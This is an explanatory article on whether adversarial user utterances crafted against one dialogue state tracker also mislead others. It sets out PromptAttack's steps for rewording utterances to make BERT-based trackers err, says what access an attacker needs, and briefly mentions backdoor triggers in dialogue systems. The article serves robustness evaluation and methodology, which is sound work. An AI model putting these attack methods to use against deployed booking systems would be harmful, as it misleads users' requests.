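# Transfer of adversarial utterances between dialogue state trackers

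## Dialogue state trackers, adversarial utterances and transfer

A task-oriented dialogue system helps a person complete a task through conversation, such as booking a table or finding a train. One of its components, the dialogue state tracker (tracker for short), turns the conversation so far into a structured record of what the user has asked for. The other components use this record to query a database and choose the system's next reply, so if the tracker records "expensive" when the user asked for something cheap, both the query and the reply will be wrong.

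Dialogue state trackers learn from example conversations, and small changes of wording can make them err on requests that any human reader would still understand. An adversarial utterance is one that someone has altered to cause such an error, usually by working with a single tracker. Researchers call it transfer when the same utterance also misleads trackers that were not used to make it. A high error rate on a second tracker is not enough to show transfer, because the errors may have other causes.

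### The belief state and its score

Trackers record requests as slots and values. A slot is a field, such as restaurant-price range, and a value is its content, such as cheap. The first part of the slot's name, here restaurant, gives the domain. The belief state is the set of all slot-value pairs that hold at a given turn.

Take a user who asks for a restaurant in the centre of town and, one turn later, adds that the food should be British and the booking for 18:00. Li, Yavuz and colleagues (2020), in *CoCo*, use this case to illustrate the task. The correct belief states are:

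| After turn | Belief state |
|---|---|
| 1 | restaurant-area = centre |
| 2 | restaurant-area = centre; restaurant-food = British; restaurant-book time = 18:00 |

The user does not repeat "centre" in the second turn, but the request still stands, so the pair stays in the state. Slots the user has not mentioned hold the value "none". A slot holds "dontcare" when the user says that anything will do.

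Joint goal accuracy, the standard score, is the share of turns on which the whole predicted state matches the label:

joint goal accuracy = (turns with predicted state = correct state) / (all turns)

Suppose a tracker returns centre, British and 18:30 after the second turn. The area and food are right, and the hotel, taxi and train slots are correctly empty, but the turn scores zero because the time is wrong. A tracker can therefore have high slot accuracy and much lower joint goal accuracy. In *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019) reported 96.92% slot accuracy for their tracker, TRADE, but only 48.62% joint goal accuracy. If errors were independent across 30 slots, joint goal accuracy would be about 39% (0.9692 to the 30th power). The actual score is higher, presumably because errors cluster in the same turns.

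Because the score covers the accumulated state, one early mistake can cause several failed turns in a row. A tracker that misses "centre" in the first turn and never recovers it also fails the second turn, even if it gets "British" and "18:00" right. This matters for attacks because a failed turn is not always caused by the utterance in that turn.

Most of the published tests use MultiWOZ 2.1, a collection of over 10,000 dialogues across seven domains. Pairs of crowdworkers produced the original conversations by text chat. One had a goal, such as booking a hotel and a taxi to it, while the other played the system, using a database and recording the dialogue state. The workers made enough errors in recording the state that Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019), in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, had the states annotated again, which changed labels in 40% of the turns. They also merged variant spellings, and the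 number of distinct labels for restaurant price range in the training set fell from 11 to 5. The usual test setting keeps five domains (restaurant, hotel, attraction, taxi and train) with 30 domain-slot pairs. Wu and colleagues left out hospital and police because these have few dialogues and appear only in the training set.

The labels remain imperfect. Li and colleagues sampled 100 turns from the original test set and asked three judges whether each exchange expressed exactly what its label recorded. The majority said yes for 85% of the turns. Scores also depend on how researchers clean the labels. The same team reports 55.04% for TripPy, another of the trackers, under TripPy's own cleaning rules and 61.3% under a rival system's rules. This difference of about six points is as large as the drop many attacks cause, so comparing scores before and after an attack means little unless the same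 script produced both.

### How three trackers reach an answer

Dong, He and colleagues (2023) ran the main published transfer experiment using *PromptAttack*, a method that learns to reword user utterances so that a tracker makes errors. They crafted the utterances on TripPy and then tested them on TRADE, SimpleTOD and CoCo-trained TripPy, which has the same design as TripPy but was also trained on extra generated conversations. How similar these trackers are matters for any claim that errors transfer between them.

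TripPy fills slots by copying. Heck, van Niekerk and colleagues (2020), in *TripPy*, start from BERT, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of general text, and train it further on dialogues. At each turn BERT encodes the user's utterance, the system utterance before it and the earlier history, up to 512 tokens in all. A token here is a WordPiece unit, meaning a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Each slot then has a gate, a small classifier that picks one of five classes:

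- "none": the slot takes no value in this turn.
- "dontcare": any value is acceptable.
- "span": the user states the value, and the model copies it by predicting where it starts and ends in the text.
- "inform": the user accepts something the system offered, and the model copies it from a memory of the system's offers.
- "refer": the value already sits in another slot, as when a taxi should go to the restaurant just booked.

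Yes-or-no slots such as hotel parking use the classes "true" and "false" instead of the copying classes. In *Improving Dialogue State Tracking by Joint Slot Modeling* (2021), the class determines which source the model copies from, so a wrong class is enough to lose the value, however well the copying would have worked.

TripPy also relies on its own earlier output. The "refer" class copies from the state the model has already predicted. The gates receive yes-or-no signals showing which slots are already filled, and when a gate outputs "none", the slot keeps its old value. Heck and colleagues added the model's parts in steps to measure what each contributed. Copying spans from the current turn alone gave 42.63% joint goal accuracy. Adding the two other copying routes raised this to 49.23%, dialogue history to 52.58%, and signals about offered and filled slots to 54.08%. The finished model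 reached 55.29%.

TRADE is the oldest of the designs and contains no pretrained language model. (The "transferable" in its full name refers to sharing knowledge between domains such as trains and taxis, not to attacks.) Its encoder is a recurrent network that processes the dialogue word by word, in both directions, and keeps a running summary. It takes whole words as input and represents each by combining GloVe vectors, which other researchers had derived from general text, with character-based vectors. These vectors are the only pretrained part of the model.

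For each of the 30 domain-slot pairs, TRADE runs a separate decoding pass that generates a value one word at a time. Two probability distributions compete at every step. One covers the model's vocabulary; the other covers the words of the dialogue itself. A learned weight p between 0 and 1 mixes them:

P(word) = p × P(word from the vocabulary) + (1 − p) × P(word from the dialogue)

TRADE is a pointer-generator, so it can copy a word from the conversation or generate one that never occurred there. If its three-way slot gate outputs "none" or "dontcare", the model discards the generated value and records the gate's output instead. TRADE uses only the dialogue history as input, not its earlier belief states.

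*A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues, 2020) presents SimpleTOD, which treats the whole task as text completion. The model is a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model pretrained to predict the next token, or of its smaller relative DistilGPT2. Its input is the conversation so far, with markers that separate user from system. It writes the state as plain text, in triplets such as "restaurant area centre", and then writes the system's action and reply. Like BERT, it splits text into sub-word fragments, but it uses byte-pair encoding and has a different set of fragments. It truncates sequences longer than 1,024 tokens.

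Most of SimpleTOD's accuracy depends on pretraining. It reached 55.76% joint goal accuracy with GPT-2's weights, but the same 12-layer network reached 20.17% with random starting weights. Removing the markers that separate user from system lowered accuracy almost as much, to 21.5%. SimpleTOD does not receive its earlier belief states as input, so it writes the complete state at every turn. Within a turn, though, each triplet becomes context for the next, so a wrong first slot could in principle cause errors in later ones.

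| | TripPy | TRADE | SimpleTOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | WordPiece fragments | whole words | byte-pair fragments |
| Pretraining | BERT-base | word and character vectors only | GPT-2 or DistilGPT2 |
| Source of a value | copied from the dialogue or from memory | generated or copied, word by word | written out token by token |
| Reuses its earlier belief state | yes | no | no |
| Joint goal accuracy on unaltered test turns, as Dong and colleagues measured it | 61.3% | 49.4% | 56.0% |

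Despite these differences, the trackers all learned the task from MultiWOZ, so they trained on the same conversations, with the same habits of phrasing and the same labelling mistakes. Even trackers with almost nothing in common architecturally can therefore have the same gaps in their training data.

### What counts as an adversarial utterance

Most of the research on such attacks began in computer vision, where *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an input designed to make a model err while still resembling a valid input to a human. The resemblance requirement must be stricter for trackers, because an altered sentence can look normal and yet ask for something else. Dong and colleagues therefore require that the altered utterance make the tracker output a wrong belief state, and that it read fluently and leave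 the slot and value information unchanged.

Their running example is the sentence "I am looking for cheap food", for which the correct pair is restaurant-price range = cheap. An attacker may change other words but must keep "cheap", because replacing it with "expensive" would make "expensive" the correct answer. The attack succeeds if the tracker then returns "expensive", or if it returns "none" and so misses the request.

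The designs suggest that these two errors are easier to provoke in some trackers and dialogues than in others. TripPy copies its values, so it can return "expensive" only if that value is in the text of the conversation or in one of its memories. TRADE and SimpleTOD can generate the word without copying it. A "none" from TripPy's gate causes an error only when the slot was empty or held an outdated value, because the tracker otherwise keeps the value it had. If the user asked for something cheap two turns ago and now repeats the request, missing the second mention leaves the correct value in place.

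Errors may also last longer in some trackers than in others. If TripPy misses a value when it is first mentioned, the value will tend to stay missing until a later turn mentions it again. SimpleTOD can still pick up the value at any later turn, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues saw it correct some earlier mistakes once further turns had added context. One altered utterance could then cause several failed turns in a row in TripPy and only one in SimpleTOD, even if both were equally easy to mislead.

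### Transfer and two things that resemble it

An attacker crafts adversarial utterances on a source tracker. A different tracker that later receives the same utterances is a target tracker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to a model, including its parameters, while in a black-box attack the attacker can only observe its outputs. Transfer requires neither kind of access to the target, because the attacker can build or download a source tracker, experiment on it freely, and send only the finished utterances to the target.

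Wiyatno and colleagues define transferability as the property that examples generated to fool one model can also fool others. Dong and colleagues use much the same wording. Neither definition requires that a given example actually fooled the first model, and a good deal hangs on this. A stricter version starts from the flip: a turn that a tracker got right on the original utterance and wrong on the altered one. Write x for the original utterance, x′ for the altered one, and y for the belief state that is correct for both. Strict transfer then requires all of the following:

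source(x) = y and source(x′) ≠ y, and target(x) = y and target(x′) ≠ y

Suppose TripPy is the source, SimpleTOD is the target, and both return "cheap" for the original utterance. If both return "none" for the altered utterance, that is a strict transfer. If TripPy still returns "cheap" and only SimpleTOD fails, the attack failed on the source, so SimpleTOD's error is not a transfer. A plain count of the target's errors would include both cases as successes. It would also include turns that the target already got wrong on the original utterance, which for TRADE is about half of all turns.

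Counting strict transfers does not show why they happen. Two trackers may both flip because the attacker used the source tracker to find a weakness they share, which is the interesting case. They may also both flip on an input that was not fitted to either one.

A shared failure is an error that several trackers make on the same kind of input, whether or not any of them was used to craft it. Li and colleagues provide an example with CoCo, a method that generates test conversations by writing new user turns with unfamiliar values and unusual combinations of slots, without using any tracker. On the hardest version, joint goal accuracy fell from 49.4% to 18.6% for TRADE and from 61.3% to 35.5% for TripPy, and SimpleTOD also dropped heavily. Li and colleagues discuss this result as transferability across models. The result is useful, but it doesn't show errors transferring between trackers, because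 there was no source tracker. A gap in the trackers' common training data would explain it at least as well.

Fragility is a property of the target tracker alone. A fragile tracker loses accuracy under many kinds of edits, including careless ones. Dong and colleagues used a toolkit to imitate hesitant speech by adding "um", repeating words, restarting sentences and inserting corrections such as "sorry, I mean". No tracker guided these edits. TripPy lost 4.8 points of joint goal accuracy, while SimpleTOD lost 17.2 and TRADE 17.7. The corrections put a competing value into the sentence, which makes the test harder than noise alone, but TripPy was given the same test. Anyone who crafted utterances on TripPy and then saw large losses on SimpleTOD and TRADE would therefore need to ask how much accuracy those two would have lost under unguided edits.

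A tracker that is fragile to one kind of edit can be robust to another. When Li and colleagues paraphrased test utterances by translating them into German and back, none of the three trackers lost more than about two points. Trackers can also do badly on dialogues that nobody has altered. According to *Modeling Long Context for Task-Oriented Dialogue State Generation* (2020), TRADE's joint accuracy on the first edition of MultiWOZ dropped below 22% on dialogues longer than 200 tokens, which made up about 27% of the test cases. Length may not be the only cause, since long dialogues usually have more slots to get right, but a test set with many of them would make almost any attack on TRADE look effective.

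An attacker who cannot access the target can build a source tracker and search for utterances that mislead it, but this takes time and computation, and is worthwhile only if the search finds weaknesses the target shares with the source. If the target is fragile, random rewording would work nearly as well. If both trackers fail because of the same gap in their training data, the attacker needs to know what that gap is, and a source tracker helps little with that. Keeping a tracker's parameters secret gives little protection if utterances crafted on a public model also mislead it, and none against an attacker who needs no model.

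A tester who wants a benchmark for comparing trackers has nearly the opposite interest from an attacker, and needs inputs that are hard for reasons unconnected with any one tracker. Li and colleagues make this point when they distinguish their method from attacks that edit test examples to hurt a particular model. Utterances selected because they changed TripPy's predictions put TripPy at a disadvantage, and perhaps CoCo-trained TripPy too, so a ranking on that set would partly measure how closely each tracker resembles TripPy. Shared failures are useful to this tester, but they confound the attacker's question, so an experiment on transfer has to subtract them.

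## Making adversarial utterances and checking that their labels still hold

A transfer test needs altered utterances whose belief states are still correct. PromptAttack produces the alterations automatically. People have to check the belief states, because checking them with another tracker would mean assuming that it interprets the altered utterances correctly.

### How PromptAttack rewrites an utterance

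PromptAttack replaces some of the words in a user utterance with words that BERT proposes. BERT learned in pretraining to fill in missing words from their context, and a model used this way is called a masked language model. The link to the source tracker is a prompt, a piece of extra input that stands in front of the utterance while BERT chooses the new words. The attacker deletes it afterwards. (*PromptAttack* is also the name of a different, later method in *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), which gets a large language model to write inputs that mislead the model itself.)

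In the discrete version, the prompt is ordinary text containing a false belief state. The attacker sends the utterance to TripPy and, for each slot TripPy fills, picks a different value at random from a dictionary of possible values. If TripPy returns "cheap", the prompt might be "belief states: restaurant-price range = expensive;".

In the continuous versions the prompt is a sequence of 5, 10 or 15 vectors, each a list of 768 numbers. This is the size of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside TripPy. The prompt's vectors need not correspond to any real word, and the same prompt serves for every utterance. To find good ones, Dong and colleagues put the vectors in front of the embeddings of each training utterance and measured TripPy's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from a chosen belief state. They then adjusted the vectors and left TripPy's own parameters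 fixed. The two continuous versions differ in the belief state they use:

maximising version: choose p to maximise the average of L(B, f(p; e))

minimising version: choose p to minimise the average of L(B′, f(p; e))

Here p is the prompt, e the embedded utterance, f the tracker and L its loss, and the average is over all user utterances in the training set. B is the correct belief state, and B′ is the same state with every non-empty value replaced by "none". The maximising version therefore pushes TripPy away from the right answer in any direction, such as towards "expensive" when the user asked for "cheap". The minimising version pushes it towards one particular mistake, missing the request. Tuning took ten passes through the training data, and the team kept the prompt that gave the lowest joint goal accuracy on the validation set.

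All versions then fill in words the same way. The attacker masks words at random, excluding values in the belief state, words related to the slots, and stopwords (common function words such as "the" and "of"). BERT receives the prompt and the masked utterance and fills the gaps. The lightest setting masks a tenth of the eligible tokens but always at least one, for an average of one token per utterance and a perturbation ratio of 7.7%. The heaviest masks every eligible token, for an average of 4.4 tokens and a ratio of 28.1%. Most utterances have few eligible tokens, and 95.5% have fewer than ten.

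One of Dong and colleagues' own examples is the question "Can you give me the address of the adc theatre please?", for which the correct pair is attraction-name = adc theatre. With the discrete version, it would go through these steps:

1. TripPy processes the question and returns "adc theatre".
2. The attacker draws another attraction, say Broughton House Gallery, and writes "belief states: attraction-name = broughton house gallery;".
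3. The attacker masks "address". The words "adc theatre" are a value, so they stay.
4. BERT receives the false state followed by "Can you give me the ___ of the adc theatre please?" and fills the gap.
5. The attacker deletes the false state and sends the finished question to a tracker.

In the published example, the discrete version filled the gap with "name", and the tracker still found the theatre. A continuous version filled it with "support", and the tracker returned "none". BERT sometimes restores the original word, which leaves no attack. Dong and colleagues report that generation succeeds between 94% and 96% of the time.

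TripPy's influence on the finished utterance is indirect. The prompt was tuned to make TripPy fail when the prompt was part of its input, but the actual attack leaves the prompt out of that input. The prompt affects the utterance only through the words BERT uses to fill the gaps. BERT selects these words by their probability given the prompt and the surrounding text, and the published procedure does not test several candidates on TripPy and keep the most damaging. TripPy's encoder was initialized from the same BERT model, which may be why prompt vectors tuned on TripPy also have a useful effect on BERT. Still, some of the damage could come from replacing words, whatever the prompt.

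### What access the attack requires

Dong and colleagues state that their approach needs only the tracker's output, not its parameters, which is true of the discrete version. Anyone who can send text to TripPy and see the resulting belief state can write the false prompt, using at least one query per utterance. A booking system's ordinary customers usually don't have this access, because they see its replies but not the belief state behind them.

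The claim does not fit the continuous versions as the paper describes them. The team tuned the vectors with Adam, a standard optimiser that uses gradients, which measure how fast and in which direction the loss changes as each number in the prompt changes. Calculating these gradients means working backwards through the tracker's layers, which requires its parameters even though they stay fixed. The attacker also has to insert vectors at the embedding layer, which a service that accepts only text does not allow. In principle someone could estimate the gradients by trying many small changes, but five vectors already contain 3,840 numbers, and the paper reports no such procedure. In the previous section's terms, the tuning is a white-box attack on the source tracker.

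The claim is easier to defend for the last stage alone. Once the prompt exists, making further utterances takes no access to any tracker.

A developer testing their own tracker can use either version. An outsider who can query the tracker and see its belief states can use the discrete one directly. An outsider without that access has to rely on transfer. They could tune a continuous prompt on a copy of TripPy trained from public code and the public MultiWOZ data.

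### How changed meanings pass for transfer

An altered utterance keeps the original's label, the belief state recorded as correct. If the edit changes what the user is asking for, that label no longer applies. Trackers that understand the new sentence will then all return the same new state and be marked wrong, which looks like strong transfer.

PromptAttack protects the values themselves, so one might expect the labels to be safe. The examples that Dong and colleagues publish in their error analysis suggest otherwise:

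| Original wording | Altered wording | Label | TripPy's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| train to Cambridge arriving at 10:15 | train to Cambridge university at 10:15 | train-arriveBy = 10:15 | train-leaveAt = 10:15 |
| departing from cambridge going to kings lynn | departing from cambridge street to kings lynn | train-departure = cambridge | train-departure = cambridge street |
| Any interesting boats | Any fishing boats | attraction-type = boats | attraction-type = fishing boats |
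| How about 1 night? | How about 1 hour? | hotel-book stay = 1 | hotel-book stay = two |
| entertainment close to the restaurant | entertainment close to the internet | attraction-type = entertainment | attraction-type = none |

Most readers would take the altered train request to mean a departure at 10:15, so TripPy's answer is reasonable and the label is wrong. "Cambridge street" is also a fair reading of the altered text. Both edits kept the value but changed a word next to it. In the train request, that word showed what the time referred to, and in the other, it marked where the place name ended. The boat label is debatable. So is the hotel label, since nobody books a room for one hour, but "two" is wrong on any reading. Only the last row shows the kind of error the attack was meant to find. The sentence is odd, but the user clearly still wants entertainment, and the tracker misses it.

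The full list has ten cases, and on a plain reading the label clearly still holds in only two of them. Dong and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate problems, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problems are. The cases do show that the list of protected words is too narrow. "Star" in "three star place" and "leaves" in "a train that leaves leicester" were both replaced, although the first marks "three" as a star rating and the second marks Leicester as the departure point. The team names this as something to fix in future work.

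Even a small share of bad edits can do a lot of damage, because they are far more likely than good ones to count as successes. Take some invented numbers. Suppose 5% of edits change the correct belief state, TripPy's output differs from the old label on 90% of these, and TripPy makes a real error on 10% of the remaining edits. The share of apparent successes with an outdated label is then:

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 32%

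Suppose these apparent successes are tested on a second tracker that also departs from the old label on 90% of the bad edits, and that only 10% of TripPy's real errors carry over to it. The apparent transfer rate is 0.32 × 0.90 + 0.68 × 0.10, or about 36%, when the true rate is 10%.

Research on text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative, gives good reason to expect edits that change a text's meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review whose verdict was reversed when an attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowdworkers judged word substitutions from several attacks and tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw its context. The same paper found that taking candidates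 from a masked language model's 48 or 50 most likely words does not work without a further limit on how far they may stray from the original word. PromptAttack has no such limit, and BERT predicts words that fit the gap, such as "university" after "Cambridge", whether or not they preserve the original meaning.

### What people thought of the altered utterances

Dong and colleagues asked three graduate students in computer science to rate 150 sentences from 1 to 5, both for how grammatical each sentence was and for how well it preserved the meaning of the original. Fifty were originals, and the others came from the minimising version at its lightest and heaviest settings.

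| | Perturbation ratio | Meaning | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utterances | none | – | 4.8 |
| Lightest setting | 7.7% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Heaviest setting | 28.1% | 3.3 | 3.8 |

All the adversarial utterances in this sample had already misled the tracker. This is the right group to examine for a transfer test, since strict transfer counts only utterances that flipped the source tracker's prediction. Because of this selection, the ratings don't describe PromptAttack's output in general, which may preserve meaning better.

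The paper's main results use the heaviest setting, and the lightest misled TripPy only about a quarter as often. Combining the 4.3 for meaning with the headline success rate is therefore misleading, because they come from two different attacks.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that judges should, on average, give an edit at least 4 out of 5 ("agree") for preserving meaning. The scales are not identical, but the lightly edited group's average of 4.3 would meet this threshold and the heavily edited group's 3.3 would not. The threshold also applies to each edit separately, and a group average can hide edits that fall below it. Nine of the 50 lightly edited utterances could have scored the minimum of 1 and the average would still round to 4.3. In the heavily edited group, an average of 3.3 means that at least 11 of the 50 scored below 4.

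Automatic measures don't fill this gap. Dong and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model finds a text more predictable. Perplexity barely rose, from 173.7 for the originals to 177.6 for the heavily edited utterances, but the human grammar score fell by a full point. They also treated a low perturbation ratio as a sign that an edit preserves the meaning, but changing "arriving" to "university" is enough to make a label wrong.

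For a transfer test, it is more useful for annotators to judge which belief state an altered utterance calls for than to rate its meaning. Asking for the "support" of a theatre instead of its address changes the meaning, but the user still names the same theatre, so the original belief state may well still be correct. In the train example, the time could lose its role even if the sentence otherwise looks much like the original.

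### Labels that were wrong before the attack

MultiWOZ's own annotation errors cause similar trouble. When Eric and colleagues produced version 2.1, they found values recorded one or more turns late, values recorded under two slots at once, and "Thursday" entered as a train's departure time. Their most frequent correction, made 6,279 times, changed "none" to "dontcare".

Many errors remained. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) corrected belief states in a further 17.3% of utterances. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) traces the inconsistencies to annotators who interpreted the same conversations differently even when trying to apply the same rules. The most useful version for testing is probably *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021), for which Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz went through the validation and test sets of version 2.1 twice themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers. They changed the belief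 state in 39.7% of test turns. Five computer science students then compared the two versions on 50 dialogues, and preferred the new label in around 20% of cases and the old one in about 1%. The 20% figure is lower than 39.7% presumably in part because some changes only unified spellings, such as "guest houses" and "guest house".

A missing label can cause correct trackers to be marked wrong. One user in the test data asks for "a place to dine in the centre of town", but version 2.1 leaves the restaurant's area empty. Two trackers that correctly return "centre" are both marked wrong, with or without an attack. A plain count would record this as a shared failure, while strict transfer leaves the turn out.

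Strict transfer does not guard against wrong labels when trackers have learned the annotators' mistakes. In another test dialogue, the system recommends a museum and mentions that it is in the centre. The user replies, "That sounds good. Could I get their phone number?" Version 2.1 records attraction-area = centre, while version 2.4 leaves the slot empty because the user never asked for an area. Unnecessary labels like this make up more than 10% of the errors that Ye and colleagues corrected. If the training data contain similar labels, TripPy could learn to copy the area from its memory of the system's offers, and SimpleTOD could learn to generate it. Both would then match the faulty label on the original utterance. Suppose an edit to "That sounds good" makes both trackers leave the area empty. Both now give the right answer, but the 2.1 labels count them as going from correct to incorrect,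 so the turn satisfies every condition for strict transfer.

Dong and colleagues used version 2.1. Someone repeating the experiment can score the same trackers against version 2.4 without retraining them, because Ye and colleagues left the training labels unchanged. The choice also affects how the trackers compare:

| | Joint goal accuracy on 2.1 | Joint goal accuracy on 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| TripPy | 55.2% | 64.8% |
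| SimpleTOD | 51.8% | 57.2% |
| TRADE | 45.6% | 55.1% |

TripPy's lead over SimpleTOD grows from 3.4 to 7.6 points, by calculation, although the conversations are unchanged. Ye and colleagues suggest that SimpleTOD gains least because it generates values without a copying mechanism.

Better labels cannot settle every case, because some utterances are ambiguous. A user who says "the hotel does not need to have internet though" may want a hotel without internet or may not care either way. Someone who asks for "a hotel with 4 stars" may insist on a hotel or just want a place to stay. Most cases where the students preferred the old label concerned this hotel-type slot. Ye and colleagues labelled it using the whole dialogue, while the students tended to go by the conversation up to that point.

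### A checking procedure

These problems call for a check on every altered utterance that flipped the source tracker, since all of them enter the transfer count. Starting from the version 2.4 labels, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. **Check the values by program.** Discard any utterance that has lost a value its label depends on or gained a competing one. Flag edits that touch a value's neighbours or words that give it a role, such as "arriving", "from" and "star".
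2. **Have people label the belief state afresh.** Give at least three annotators the conversation up to and including the altered utterance. They should not see the original utterance, its label, later turns or any tracker's output.
3. **Mix in unaltered utterances.** The rate at which annotators disagree about these shows how much of the disagreement the edits caused.
4. **Drop disputed turns.** Keep a turn only if the annotators agree with one another and with the inherited label. Decide this before looking at the target tracker's results.

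Hiding the original is important because, as *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* warns, people who see two nearly identical sentences may call them similar even when their meanings differ. Someone who has just seen "arriving at 10:15" will also find it hard to interpret the altered train request without being influenced by that time. Later turns stay hidden because the tracker doesn't have them either.

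Labelling by hand is manageable. In *TCAB*, five workers labelled each of 5,581 attacked texts. A belief state takes longer to label than a review, but annotators don't need to fill in all 30 slots each time. Ye and colleagues checked only the slots whose values come from the current turn, an average of about 1.2 per turn, and carried the others forward.

Dropping every disputed turn is deliberately strict, and it loses some real errors, such as TripPy's "two" for a stay of "1 hour". To keep these, a tester could accept any state that a reasonable annotator might give and count a failure only when the tracker returns none of them. This recovers some data, but the tester then has to decide which states are reasonable.

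Few successful attacks may remain after such a check. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked whether valid attacks are possible under strict requirements, and found that people could produce a substantial number of word substitutions that misled a classifier and kept the meaning. A tester whose automatic attack yields very few valid examples could therefore have people write the edits.

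The results should include the attack success rate before and after the check. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends this kind of comparison for classifiers, where a good attack has nearly the same rate before and after. Any unguided edits used as a control should be checked too. Dong and colleagues had BERT fill the same number of gaps without a prompt, always taking the least likely of its 20 best candidates. The result scored 2.8 for meaning, against 3.3 for PromptAttack, so such a control would probably lose more utterances in the check. Without the check, more of the control's apparent successes would come from changed meanings, and the prompt would seem to add less than it does.

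## Measuring transfer between two trackers

Once the altered utterances have passed the label check, a tester can run them through a second tracker, the target, and count its errors. The count means little until the tester has chosen a target tracker, decided which turns to include in the denominator of the error rate, and estimated how many errors the target would have made on edits created without using the source tracker.

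### Choosing the target trackers

Trackers can differ in their design, their training dialogues, and their random starting weights. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) studied these kinds of differences separately in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that named adversarial examples. They crafted altered images on one network and tested them on networks with different starting weights, numbers of layers or training settings. They also split a set of handwritten digits into two halves of 30,000 images and tested whether images crafted on a network trained on one half misled a network trained on the other. In both cases, a fairly large share of the altered images misled the second network.

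The same plan works for trackers. Divide the MultiWOZ training dialogues into halves A and B, train the source tracker on half A, and train four targets:

| Target | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Same design, half A, new random start | whether the edits exploit more than one particular training run | whether design or data is responsible, since both are the same |
| Same design, half B | how much transfer depends on having learned from the same dialogues | anything about other designs |
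| New design, half A | how much transfer survives a change of design | which part of the design matters |
| New design, half B | what an attacker with neither the target's design nor its data could achieve | why the rate is high or low |

Every tracker in this plan trains on the same number of dialogues. If one target had only half as much training data as the source, it would be less accurate for a reason unrelated to the attack.

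The same pool of crowdworkers wrote the dialogues in both halves, and the same annotators' habits shaped the labels, so a gap that runs through all of MultiWOZ will be present in both. Two copies of TripPy also start from the same pretrained BERT, whichever half they are trained on. Transfer between halves therefore rules out only the explanation that both trackers memorised the same conversations.

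A new tracker design changes many things at once. Going from TripPy to SimpleTOD changes the tokenisation, the pretraining, the method of producing values and the use of earlier belief states. To find out which of these matters, a tester has to change one and keep the rest fixed, for example by giving TripPy a different pretrained encoder. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) takes this approach to studying hidden triggers planted in a dialogue system's training data. Its experiments change either the language and corpus, the wording of the trigger, or the task domain, while keeping the rest of the attack and its scoring the same.

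Filling several cells of the grid can reveal patterns that a single average would hide. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) compared transfer within one learning technique, such as from one neural network to another, with transfer across techniques, such as from a decision tree to a neural network. Neural networks were strongly vulnerable to examples crafted on other neural networks but fairly resistant to those crafted on other kinds of model. TripPy, TRADE and SimpleTOD are all neural networks, so transfer between any two of them counts as transfer within one technique.

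In the published experiment, TRADE and SimpleTOD count as new designs trained on the same dialogues. CoCo-trained TripPy is harder to classify because it was trained on extra conversations. A comparison with it tests the effect of more data, while a comparison with a tracker trained on half B would test the effect of different data.

### Scores and denominators

A flip has an opposite, which matters for the arithmetic. Call it a recovery when a tracker gets a turn wrong on the original utterance and right on the altered one. The change in joint goal accuracy is a net figure, because recoveries cancel flips:

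accuracy lost = (flips − recoveries) / (all turns)

The flip rate is a gross figure. It ignores recoveries and divides by the turns that were able to flip:

flip rate = flips / (turns the target got right on the original utterance)

The strict transfer rate considers only utterances that flipped the source tracker:

strict transfer rate = (turns that flip both trackers) / (turns that flip the source and that the target got right on the original utterance)

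The net change in accuracy can be much smaller than the share of turns whose result changes. When Dong and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the test utterances, TRADE lost only 0.6 points of joint goal accuracy, but the attack success rate was 14.1%. They define this rate as the share of generated adversarial examples that mislead the model, without saying whether they include turns the model already got wrong. If a success means making a correct prediction wrong, the denominator can hardly be all turns, because one of their rates for SimpleTOD is 60% and SimpleTOD got only 56% of turns right to begin with. Dividing by originally correct turns fits better. On that reading, the figures imply that about 7.0% of all TRADE's turns went from right to wrong and about 6.4% from wrong to right, so paraphrasing changed the result on more than one turn in eight.

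Some recoveries will be real improvements, where the new wording happened to be clearer. Others will come from a tracker that is unstable on the turn and reaches the right state by chance the second time. Both kinds should be reported, because an attack that causes many flips and many recoveries has a different effect from one that only causes errors.

An invented example shows how much a transfer rate depends on its denominator. A target tracker gets 560 of 1,000 original turns right. An attacker uses a source tracker to alter one utterance for each turn. With the altered utterances, the target gets 220 turns wrong that it had got right, and 40 right that it had got wrong. The source gets 110 turns wrong that it had got right. The target had got 80 of those 110 right with the original utterances, and it gets 60 of those 80 wrong with the altered ones.

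| What the figure describes | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | (220 − 40) / 1,000 | 18 points |
| Flips among all altered utterances | 220 / 1,000 | 22% |
| Flip rate | 220 / 560 | 39% |
| Target's errors on altered utterances, whatever their cause | 620 / 1,000 | 62% |
| Strict transfers among all the source's flips | 60 / 110 | 55% |
| Strict transfer rate | 60 / 80 | 75% |
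| Strict transfers among the target's flips | 60 / 220 | 27% |

Someone could call almost any of these the transfer rate. The 62% is the worst choice, because it includes 400 turns that the target got wrong both before and after the edit. The 55% is more reasonable, but it counts 30 turns as failed attacks when the attack could not have flipped them, because the target was already wrong. With this denominator, a less accurate tracker looks more robust.

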